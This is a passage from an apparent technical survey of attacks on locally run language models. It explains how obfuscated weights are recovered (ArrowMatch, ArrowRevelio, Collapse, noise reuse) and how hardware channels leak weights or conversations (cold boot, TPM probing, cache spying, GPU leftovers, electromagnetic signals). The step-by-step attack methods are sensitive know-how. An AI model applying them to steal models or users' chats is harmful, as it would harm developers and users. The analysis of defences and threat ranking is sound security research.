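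Less arithmetic doesn't guarantee a fast system. In the same paper's test of ArrowCloak, one block of BERT-Base (an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it) took 923 milliseconds, and the graphics chip was computing for about 6 of them. The rest was spent disguising the weights, moving data and correcting the answers. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so a carefully written version should be much faster, but data would still have to move between the TEE and the graphics chip at every layer.

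### A worked example

Take the weights W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], whose columns are (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the input x = [1, 1]. The true answer is [1 + 3, 2 + 4] = [4, 6]. A TEE that uses scaling and permutation would proceed as follows:

1. It multiplies the columns by 2 and 5, giving [[2, 10], [6, 20]].
2. It swaps the columns and releases [[10, 2], [20, 6]].
3. The chip multiplies x by the released matrix and returns [30, 8].
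4. The TEE swaps the two numbers back to get [8, 30], then divides by 2 and 5 to get [4, 6].

The chip never receives the original matrix, but the released column (10, 20) is five times the original (2, 4), and (2, 6) is twice the original (1, 3). If each column is drawn as an arrow, scaling changes the arrow's length and swapping changes its place in the matrix, but both arrows still point in their original directions.

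The directions help an attacker who has the public model the company started from. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so suppose the public columns were (1.1, 2.9) and (2.1, 3.9). The attacker can compare directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. The released column (10, 20) scores 0.995 against the first public column and 0.9995 against the second, so it must be the second column in disguise.

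The two scores are close because these arrows have only two dimensions. In a real layer, each column has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and unrelated columns tend to be nearly at right angles to each other, so the correct match is much easier to spot.

### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

In *Game of Arrows*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, Wang, Dong and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack called ArrowMatch. It undoes the permutation by matching directions, then uses the model's answers to a small set of questions to work out each column's length. They tested it against five schemes, using four language models and seven datasets. ArrowMatch recovered the private weights with more than 98% accuracy, and the stolen models worked about as well as if the developer had used no protection.

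*LoRO* also found that earlier schemes left their weights statistically similar to the public model's, so it covers every weight with a low-rank mask.

*Game of Arrows* proposed ArrowCloak, which turns each arrow before releasing it. The TEE picks a secret direction v, made by adding up random multiples of the layer's own columns. It then replaces each column wᵢ with

w′ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers, and shuffles the columns. In the example, v could be (1, 3) + (2, 4) = (3, 7). If the TEE adds v once to the first scaled column and twice to the second, they become (5, 13) and (16, 34), and neither points in its original direction. Leaving out the shuffle, the chip returns [18, 50]. The TEE computes xv = 10, subtracts 10 and 20 to get [8, 30], and divides by 2 and 5 to get [4, 6] again.

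The extra work is small because the TEE computes only one new product, xv, for the whole layer. *Game of Arrows* reports that ArrowCloak increased the distance between disguised and original directions more than 900-fold. On an Intel processor, ArrowCloak had 2.83 times less overhead than running the whole model in the TEE.

The researchers also argued that the disguise is secure because recovering the weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies many modern encryption systems. Solving LWE means finding the secret numbers in a large set of equations whose answers each contain a small random error, which cryptographers believe is very hard.

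### The attack on ArrowCloak

In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues) showed that the LWE argument fails and that an attacker can recover the weights.

Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE requires showing that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. *Game of Arrows* instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble LWE. An easy problem can resemble a hard one, so the resemblance doesn't prove that ArrowCloak is hard to break. It is also imperfect, because LWE needs random equations and independent errors, while ArrowCloak's both come from the same trained weights.

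A faulty proof doesn't make a scheme insecure, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a practical weakness. They found one in the direction v, which ArrowCloak adds to every column of a layer. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, has four steps:

1. It finds v. The columns of the released matrix vary more along v than along any other direction, so a standard calculation called singular value decomposition picks it out. In tests on three models, the estimate was never more than 0.032 degrees off.
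2. It removes that direction from both the released columns and the public model's columns. A column of 768 numbers loses only one of its 768 dimensions.
3. It matches the released columns to the public ones by what remains, using each column once.
4. For each pair, it estimates the scaling and the amount of v, then reverses both.

ArrowRevelio correctly matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in six fine-tuned models. Three of these were classifiers, which sort text or images into categories. Their recovered copies gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-Base.

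It uses only the public model and one copy of the disguised weights, so unlike ArrowMatch, it doesn't need to query the protected model.

### Collapse

The sequence of attack and repair could have continued, with each new mixture of masks, scalings and shuffles needing its own attack. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, published in September 2026, tries to deal with all such mixtures at once. It shows that any cheap combination of the four transformations, in any order, reduces to

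W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where L is the low-rank mask. The proof works by merging steps. Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, two scalings to one scaling, and two low-rank masks to one mask of slightly higher rank. A shuffle followed by a scaling is the same as a different scaling followed by that shuffle. A designer who stacks more of these layers on top of one another therefore ends up with the same form.

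The paper's attack on this form, Collapse, assumes that the attacker has:

- the public parent model
- several differently disguised views of the same weights, at least four for the full attack
- labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data, which the attacker can get by querying the model

The attacker gets the views by running the model normally and waiting, without breaking into the TEE. The TEE periodically changes its secrets, and each change releases a new version of W′.

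Collapse has three stages:

1. **Align the views.** The attacker takes some columns from each of two views and puts them side by side. A calculation of the combined matrix's rank reveals how many columns the sets have in common. With 32 columns from each view and masks of rank 2, the rank is 36 if both sets come from the same 32 original columns, and each mismatched column raises it by one until it reaches its limit of 64. By swapping columns and repeating the test, the attacker works out which column in one view corresponds to which in the other.
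2. **Remove the low-rank mask.** The mask changes from view to view while the weights underneath stay the same. Comparing four aligned views reveals the few directions in which the masks lie, and the attacker subtracts them.
3. **Compare with the parent.** The attacker matches the remaining columns to the public model's by direction. Entries that differ unusually from the parent's probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the parent's values. Fine-tuning on the labelled examples corrects most of the remaining errors.

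The researchers tested Collapse against five published schemes and the full combined form, on ten combinations of model and task. The table shows the average accuracy of the resulting surrogate models.

| What the attacker has | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The weights with no disguise | 91.1% |
| Disguised weights and Collapse | 90.0–90.6%, depending on the scheme |
| Only the public parent and the labelled examples (the black-box baseline) | 62.5% |
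| Disguised weights, used without undoing the disguise | 40–41% |

The last row shows that the disguises work against a naive thief, who would do better to ignore the disguised weights and train the public parent. But a thief who uses Collapse gets almost as much from the disguised weights as from open ones.

The tests covered only models with up to 1.54 billion weights and classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They didn't measure how well a stolen assistant writes or holds a conversation. The researchers also kept the sparse mask the same in every view. They outline a way to handle a mask that changes, but don't test it.

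Designers meant the changing secrets to stop an attacker from building up knowledge of any one set. For these lightweight disguises, changing the secrets more often can weaken the protection, because each change gives Collapse another view to compare. Keeping one set permanently wouldn't protect ArrowCloak either, since ArrowRevelio needs only one view.

### Reusing noise

Some schemes also disguise the numbers passing between the TEE and the chip, and these disguises also take a lot of computation. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) examines TransLinkGuard, in which the TEE must put the chip's results into a secret order in the middle of each layer. If the TEE only reordered them, the chip could compare the numbers before and after and work out the order. So the TEE first adds a row of random noise, m. After the chip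 has multiplied by the weights, W, the TEE subtracts mW.

If the noise is fresh each time, the TEE has to recompute mW, which takes as much work as the multiplication it gave to the chip. Saini and colleagues timed this on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and the first token took 187 seconds with a 128-token prompt.

A shortcut reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds. The TEE prepares ten rows of noise in advance and stores the product of each row with W. Each time it needs new noise m, it combines the ten rows in new random proportions, then finds mW by combining the stored products in the same proportions.

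The blends look random, but each one is a mixture of the same ten rows. An attacker who controls the chip can exploit this by choosing what to send back to the TEE:

1. The attacker sends rows of zeros, so that only noise comes out. After about ten of these, the attacker knows every direction the noise can take and can filter it out.
2. The attacker sends a row with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, filters the result and sees where the 1 ended up.
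3. The attacker repeats this for the other positions until the whole secret order is known.

A layer of the Llama model has 14,336 positions, so attacking one took 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored exactly the same as the original on a test of school mathematics. Preparing more than ten rows only made the attack slower.

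Saini and colleagues ran the attack on their own simulation of the scheme. The attack applies only to systems that reuse prepared noise, but they argue that schemes of this kind must reuse noise to run a large model at a usable speed.

SOTER and TSQP use a similar shortcut to detect false results from the chip. The TEE hides test inputs among the real ones and compares the chip's results on them with known answers. Because the TEE blends the tests from ten prepared inputs, an attacker can learn to recognise them, return correct results for them and tamper with everything else. A user could then receive altered output even though the checks passed.

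### What a stronger mask costs

ArrowCloak's mask is weak because it uses a single direction, so an obvious repair is to use more directions. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The table compares how often the stolen model agreed with the original and how much arithmetic the TEE had to do to remove the mask. The last column gives that arithmetic as a share of what the TEE would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

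| Directions in the mask | Agreement with the original | TEE's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions in the mask, ArrowRevelio still matched 99.98% of the columns, but it failed to copy the model because the mask covered two-thirds of each column's 768 dimensions. The 48% agreement is no better than chance, since each review is either positive or negative. However, with that many directions, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the fast chip, and the mask requires almost as much computation as the fully random one.

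Strong masking can also use too much memory. *Maverick* (2026), a system for outsourcing a model's multiplications, reports a test of MOSAIC, a masking scheme from July 2026. MOSAIC's masked weights took up about 290 GB, more than ten times the memory of any phone. They needed three untrusted H200s, which are data-centre graphics chips, and those chips spent 479 milliseconds on each token.

### Schemes that these attacks have not broken

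The Collapse paper proposes its own repair. All four cheap transformations keep each column separate, so the repair blends every column with another one and does the same to the rows. The TEE releases

W′ = M₁⁻¹(W + L + S)M₂

and multiplies the input by M₁ before sending it to the chip, which cancels the M₁⁻¹. The matrices M₁ and M₂ consist mostly of zeros, so they are cheap to apply and undo. A block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, slightly less than with ArrowCloak.

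The choice of columns to blend has to be random. An earlier scheme, GroupCover, also mixes groups of weights but groups them by similarity, so an attacker might guess the groups from the public parent model.

Against the extended scheme, Collapse's surrogates averaged 62.2% accuracy, about the same as the black-box baseline, but the results varied widely. The surrogate for one small Qwen model reached 66.9% on film reviews, compared with a baseline of 51.2%, while the one for BERT-Base fell well below the baseline on another task.

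The researchers warn that they didn't adapt Collapse to the new scheme, and they don't claim that the scheme is secure in general. Their warning matters because ArrowCloak also held ArrowMatch to nearly the black-box level, but a year later researchers published an attack adapted to ArrowCloak.

*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, also blends columns, using Householder matrices, which reflect vectors, together with repeated shuffles. A layer's disguised output can go straight into the next disguised layer, so the data enters the TEE less often. This makes SLIM up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier obfuscation schemes. The evidence for its security comes from tests. Reflections and shuffles both preserve lengths and angles, so an attacker might look for a new weakness there.

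Amulet goes further by offering a proof. Mao and colleagues multiply the weights on both sides by full random matrices, P and Q, to get PWQ. Undoing a full random matrix at every layer would be too expensive for the TEE, so the masks of neighbouring layers have to cancel instead. In outline:

(xP⁻¹)(PWQ) = xWQ

The result is still masked by Q, and the next layer's disguised weights begin with Q⁻¹, which cancels it. The TEE therefore only has to mask the first input and unmask the final output, however many layers the model has.

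However, a neural network also contains non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero, and these alter the mask. Amulet rewrites these steps as larger matrix calculations, which adds to the fast chip's computation. Answers took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as with an unprotected model, but still came eight to nine times faster than when everything ran in the TEE. The largest model type tested was GPT-2, released in 2019.

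Mao and colleagues use information theory to argue that a model disguised by Amulet reveals nothing about the original weights. If the proof is right, it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which testing cannot do. The protection still depends on the TEE staying secure and on the software choosing its random matrices as the proof assumes. Reviewers at a leading conference accepted ArrowCloak's mathematical argument, which turned out to be wrong, so outsiders should check Amulet's proof before a developer relies on it.

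Developers often fine-tune a public model by leaving its weights alone and training small extra matrices, called adapters, that contain everything the model learned from private data. Keeping all the adapters in the TEE is safe but slow. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds noise during training to find which adapters would help a thief most. It shrinks those and keeps them in the TEE, and gives the rest to the fast chip with no disguise or other protection.

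AegisGuard ranks a model's adapters by how much they would help one kind of theft, keeps those that would help most in the TEE, and exposes the rest. The protected model answered two to three times faster than when the TEE held every adapter, and a thief's surrogate model reached the same accuracy, about 39%. This result is purely experimental, and a different attack might learn more from the exposed adapters.

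### When the model has no public parent

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse all compare the disguised weights with the public model the developer started from. Their results may not hold for a company that trained its own model from scratch and never released it.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the parent model matters by attacking a disguised GPT-2 with a separately trained model of the same architecture. ArrowRevelio matched 0.09% of the columns, compared with 100% when it used the parent, and the recovered model scored 51.8% on film reviews, close to chance.

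That doesn't make the lightweight disguises safe for such a model. Saini and colleagues' attack doesn't need a parent. The first two stages of Collapse don't either, so an attacker could probably still use them to remove the low-rank mask. That would leave columns of unknown order and length, and nobody has yet tested whether the attacker could continue from there.

A model's parent can also become public later. If Google trained a new version of Gemini Nano from the weights that leaked through Chrome, and released the new version only with disguised weights, the leaked copy could serve as the public parent.

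Holding attackers to the black-box level would probably also protect more of the developer's work when the model has no public parent. The 62.5% baseline came from training the public parent on a small number of examples, and a thief who had to start from random weights would probably do much worse with the same examples. But AegisGuard would be the wrong choice for this developer, because it assumes that everyone already has the main model and gives those weights to the chip undisguised.

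## What can an attacker do with the hardware itself?

Protected memory and disguised weights defend against hostile software. Most designs that use them, including TZ-LLM, assume that nobody attaches probes to the device or measures its side channels. An owner who wants the weights can do both, and so can a police laboratory with a seized phone. Some side channels don't require physical access, because another program on the same computer can measure them.

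### Reading the memory chips

TrustZone stops Android from reading secure memory, but the data is stored unencrypted in the memory chips. An attacker who reads the chips, or the wires leading to them, bypasses TrustZone's checks. Wang and colleagues expect future hardware to solve this by encrypting memory.

Language models are unusually exposed to eavesdropping on these wires because an ordinary model reads nearly all its weights for every token. A 4 GB model producing 10 tokens a second moves about 40 GB a second between memory and processor. Recording at that speed takes expensive equipment, but an attacker could collect the weights piece by piece, since the same weights cross the wires again for the next token. Reaching the wires may be harder, because many phones stack the memory on top of the processor. A laboratory would have to open up the stack and keep the phone running.

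A cold boot attack reads data from memory without tapping any wires. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges, which take a few seconds to fade after the power goes off, and longer if the chips are cold. An attacker who cuts the power and quickly restarts the device with other software can copy what remains.

*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) used a cold boot attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in AI accelerator. The attack recovered the architecture and weights of models that a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, had loaded onto it. The recovered models lost at most 0.5% in accuracy. Intel's model encryption didn't prevent the attack.

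Model weights suit this cold boot attack because a model can still work with a few wrong bits, whereas an encryption key with one wrong bit is useless until the attacker corrects it. Other cold boot methods have higher error rates, and at those rates the copied models lost up to 70% in accuracy. Won and colleagues repaired the models without the original training data by using knowledge distillation, which trains one model on another's answers.

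### What memory encryption adds and costs

A chip with memory encryption encrypts data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. The key stays inside the chip, which typically generates a new one at each start. Someone who taps the wires between the chip and memory, or copies the memory after a power cut, gets only encrypted data. Memory encryption doesn't stop an attacker who controls the operating system, because the chip decrypts memory for any software with permission to read it.

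Memory encryption has to be fast enough not to slow the model down. The TZ-LLM test board could decrypt about 9 GB a second on its processor cores, so if it had to decrypt a 4 GB model again for every token, it could produce only about two tokens a second. Memory encryption therefore needs its own circuit. In SecNPU, that circuit added modestly to the chip's area and power use.

Detecting changes takes extra memory too. If the chip stored an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data, the tags for an 8 GB model would fill 1 GB. Weights don't change while the model runs, and the chip reads them in long stretches, so one tag for every 4 KB might be enough. Those tags would fill about 16 MB. The KV cache grows with every token and would need smaller blocks and a counter to stop an attacker from restoring old contents.

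### Probing a laptop's TPM

On a laptop with a separate TPM chip, the key to the drive must travel from the TPM to the processor at startup. In BitLocker's default setup, the TPM releases the key without a PIN, and on many laptops the key crosses the circuit board unencrypted. A thief who opens the case and attaches a cheap signal recorder to the right wires can read the key as the laptop starts, then decrypt the whole drive.

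The thief would get the assistant's chat logs, memory files and model. Recall's snapshots should stay closed, because they have their own encryption.

A startup PIN prevents the attack, since the TPM won't release the key until someone enters the PIN. A TPM built into the processor has no exposed wires to probe. Some systems also encrypt the messages between the TPM and the processor.

### Flaws in secure boot and the TEE

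In secure boot, code fixed in the chip checks the first piece of startup software, which checks the next, and so on up to Android. The TEE's software loads early in this sequence. An attacker who defeats an early check can run code before the lock screen loads.

In 2026 Donjon, the security research team at cryptocurrency-wallet maker Ledger, revealed a flaw in phones with MediaTek processors. According to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds*, an attacker can connect the phone to a computer by USB before Android loads, extract the keys that protect the phone's storage and decrypt the data elsewhere. Android Authority reports that Donjon broke into a CMF Phone 1 in 45 seconds, and that the attack can also recover the PIN. Ledger estimated that the flaw could affect a quarter of Android phones, including models whose trusted execution environment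 (TEE) software comes from Trustonic.

The attacker can probably recover the PIN because they no longer have to guess it on the phone, where the TEE limits guesses. A computer can try all 10,000 four-digit PINs quickly. A long passphrase should take much longer to guess. Phones that keep one of the necessary secrets in a separate secure element should also be better protected, as long as the flaw doesn't affect that chip.

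Turning a phone off, normally the safer choice, doesn't help against this attack, which begins with the phone off. Mohammed reports in *Critical Security Flaw Exposes Millions of MediaTek-Powered Android Phones* that MediaTek has sent fixes to phone makers. Each maker still has to pass them on to owners, who then have to install them.

A flaw of this kind also threatens protected models, because anyone who can run code as the TEE can decrypt the weights in a design like TZ-LLM. Updating most phones wouldn't be enough to protect the model, since a thief needs only one outdated phone. The developer's server could refuse to send the model to phones with old firmware, but an attacker who has broken secure boot early enough may be able to forge the phone's report of its software.

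### Forensic tools and the lock state

Forensic companies sell police and other customers tools that exploit flaws in phones, often ones the phone's maker doesn't know about. If someone has unlocked the phone since it last started, the tool needs only a way past the lock screen to copy an assistant's files. If the assistant is still open, the examiner might also recover a deleted chat from memory, as ORISA did. If the phone has restarted and stayed locked, the tool has to get around the limit on passcode guesses or exploit a flaw like MediaTek's.

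Recent versions of iOS and Android make this harder by restarting a phone that has stayed locked for about three days. An examiner who can't get in before the restart loses the easier route. A long passcode and prompt updates are the user's main defences.

### Spying through the processor's cache

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. One program can't read another's private data there, but it can time its own reads. If a read is unusually fast, the data was already in the cache, so some program used it recently.

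An attacker who knows which rows of a local model's embedding table are being read can recover the conversation. The table has one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the model must look up a token's row before it can process that token.

Gao, Hu and colleagues built a spy program that works this way (*I Know What You Said*, USENIX Security, 2025). It needs no special privileges and never sends the model a question. It opens the same model file as the assistant, and the operating system saves memory by giving both programs the same copy. The spy program then repeatedly clears rows of the table from the cache and checks which ones return to it.

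The model produces its answer one token at a time, so the timing gives the order of the words. It processes the prompt's tokens in a batch, which scrambles their order. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one language model to correct errors in the recorded answer and another to put the prompt back in order, using the answer as a guide.

The attack was tested on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon3 10B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, all running in llama.cpp. The table gives the averages.

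| Measure | Model's answer | User's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the characters of the two texts | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Similarity in meaning, as scored by another model | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Texts counted as successfully leaked | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The last row makes the attack look more precise than it is. Gao and colleagues counted a text as leaked if its similarity score was above 0.77, a threshold they chose after asking 100 people to judge sample reconstructions. When they ignored the prompt's cache data and guessed the prompt from the recovered answer alone, 95.8% of prompts still passed. The character match better indicates whether an attacker would get a name or account number right. It fell to 32–34% for prompts of about 200 tokens, although most of the meaning survived.

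The attack also worked on all ten frameworks they tried, with 20 samples for each:

- LM Studio, Ollama, GPT4All, LocalAI and koboldcpp
- llama.cpp, Hugging Face Transformers and PowerInfer
- Microsoft's BitNet and Intel's IPEX-LLM

A graphics chip protected only Transformers, which looks up tokens on that chip. The other nine look them up on the main processor even when the graphics chip does the rest of the work.

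Gao and colleagues ran all their tests on Linux desktops with Intel processors. They didn't test phones, but on Android a spy app could probably open the model file only if the file shipped inside the assistant's app package.

On a laptop, malware can often just copy the chat log, which is easier than spying on the cache. Cache spying would be more useful against an app that encrypts its log or, like llama.cpp, keeps none.

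An app can stop sharing the model file's memory, but this made llama.cpp load 17% more slowly and use nearly 32% more memory when several copies ran at once. Some operating systems merge identical memory pages, which could restore the sharing. Gao and colleagues prefer to let only approved programs share the model's memory. Some Intel processors can divide the cache between programs, but these are mostly server processors.

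### Data left in graphics chips

A graphics chip also has small, fast local memory that holds the numbers it is working on. Sorensen and Khlaaf (*LeftoverLocals*, 2024) found that chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm didn't clear this memory between programs. An ordinary program could read what the previous one had left, using fewer than ten lines of code on the graphics chip.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, an attacker could collect about 5.5 MB per read, or about 181 MB per query over the 33 layers of a model with 7 billion weights. This data included enough of the weights to identify which public model the victim was using.

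The attacker then recovered the model's answer from its last layer, which multiplies a 4 KB list of numbers by 128 MB of weights. The attacker stole the list, took the weights from the public copy of the model and multiplied the two to get the next word. The recovered text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to follow. For this demonstration, Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced llama.cpp's multiplication code with a more standard version that kept the whole list in local memory.

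Phones were harder to attack because the listening app generally couldn't use the graphics chip in the background. It had to share the screen with the victim's app or quickly take its place.

Fixes have been uneven:

- **Apple** confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 processors. An M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable in January 2024, although one older iPad appeared to have a patch.
- **Qualcomm** released a firmware patch for some devices.
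- **Imagination**, another graphics-chip designer, released a fix in December 2023 after Google found that some of its chips leaked too.
- **AMD** began releasing a new operating mode in May 2024. It clears data between programs and stops them from running on the chip at the same time.

According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the new mode can slow the computer when several programs use the chip, and an administrator has to turn it on. An AMD user who has installed every update may therefore still be exposed. A separate flaw in AMD's Linux drivers left data in the chip's much larger main memory. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* lists Linux kernel 6.10 as the first version with a fix.

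### Listening to a chip's radio emissions

A running chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the data it processes. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, used these signals to recover words from Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5. They placed a small magnetic probe under the processor and recorded the signals with a laboratory oscilloscope.

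They focused on the model's last step before it outputs each word, when it multiplies its internal state by a table covering the whole vocabulary. They turned each recording into an image showing how the signal's frequencies changed over time, then trained an image-recognition network to identify the word. Choosing from a list of 50 words, such as "cancer" and "HIV", the network was correct 97.2% of the time.

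Training took most of the effort. The researchers made 120,750 recordings, 2,415 per word, although 250 per word were enough for 89% accuracy. An attacker would make the recordings beforehand on a similar device, and then only need to place a probe near the victim's device.

Another version of the attack estimated the model's internal state and used it to rank all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. For words in the training recordings, it ranked the right one first 94.3% of the time. For new words, it ranked the right one in the top 100 67% of the time. The internal state also depends on the prompt, and the attack used it to reconstruct roughly what the user had asked.

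The conditions in the main experiments favoured the attacker. The model always output a fixed word before the target word, the processor ran at a constant speed, and an electrical signal marked when to record. A phone's processor, by contrast, changes speed constantly and runs many tasks at once. Still, the attacker can read the conversation without breaking any software, so encrypted storage and a TEE wouldn't necessarily prevent the attack. Images can leak this way too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed pictures that a Google Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator, was processing.

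Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, used these signals to recover the architecture of image models on the Edge TPU with 99.91% accuracy, but not their weights. They removed the cooling parts and scanned the chip with a motorised probe. Working one layer at a time, they ran about 5,500 possible designs on the same device and kept the one whose signal best matched the victim's. Each layer took about three hours, so a 63-layer model would take eight days. A thief usually already knows the architecture of a language model based on a public one.

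In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from image models on Nvidia's Jetson boards. The attacker has to know the model's architecture and inputs. A chip adds up a layer's result in steps that each involve only a few weights, so the attacker can guess a weight, predict the signal it would produce, and compare that prediction with recordings of the chip's signal. Collecting the recordings took ten days on an older board and one day on a newer one. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports about 15 million recordings for the older board.

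After that, each 8-bit weight took about five minutes to calculate. For a language model with 8 billion weights:

8,000,000,000 × 5 minutes = 40 billion minutes, or about 76,000 years

Even 1,000 computers sharing the work would need 76 years. At the same rate, they would need about 35 days for an adapter of 10 million weights, so a company that fine-tuned a public model has more reason to worry. *Kraken* (2026) considers an attacker who targets such adapters from further away, without opening the device or removing its heat sink.

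Chip makers can add random operations, change the order of calculations or use masking, which splits each secret number into random parts. These defenses all take extra computation. A survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found masking too demanding for AI on microcontrollers, the smallest processors. Nvidia advises preventing physical access, which a developer can't do when the attacker owns the device. Weight obfuscation might help here, because signals from the fast chip would reveal only the disguised weights.

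### Which attacks are plausible?

The table ranks the attacks from most to least plausible against three targets. The order is a judgement based on the access and equipment each attack needs, not on how often it happens.

| Rank | An ordinary user | A seized phone | A valuable proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cache or graphics-memory spying by a malicious program | A forensic tool that breaks into the running system | A flaw in the TEE or secure boot |
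| 2 | TPM probing or a secure-boot flaw, after a theft | A secure-boot flaw | Reading unencrypted memory |
| 3 | Reading memory chips | Reading memory chips | Electromagnetic measurement |
| 4 | Electromagnetic measurement | Cache, graphics-memory or electromagnetic spying | Cache or graphics-memory spying |

Of these attacks, the ones run by malicious programs matter most to an ordinary user, because one criminal can spread a program to thousands of computers. But an infostealer that copies unprotected files is a much more likely threat than any attack in the table. Most thieves want to resell a stolen device, and few would open it to read conversations.

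Side channels reveal a conversation only while it is happening, so they are of little use to police who have seized a phone and want what is already stored on it.

A thief who wants a valuable model can buy several phones, break some of them and spend months on the work. A flaw in the TEE or secure boot is the best route because it yields an exact copy of the weights and may need only a cable and a laptop. If the phone has no such flaw, the thief can try reading its unencrypted memory. Electromagnetic measurement is realistic for extracting a small model or adapter, but far too slow for a whole language model at the speeds measured so far.
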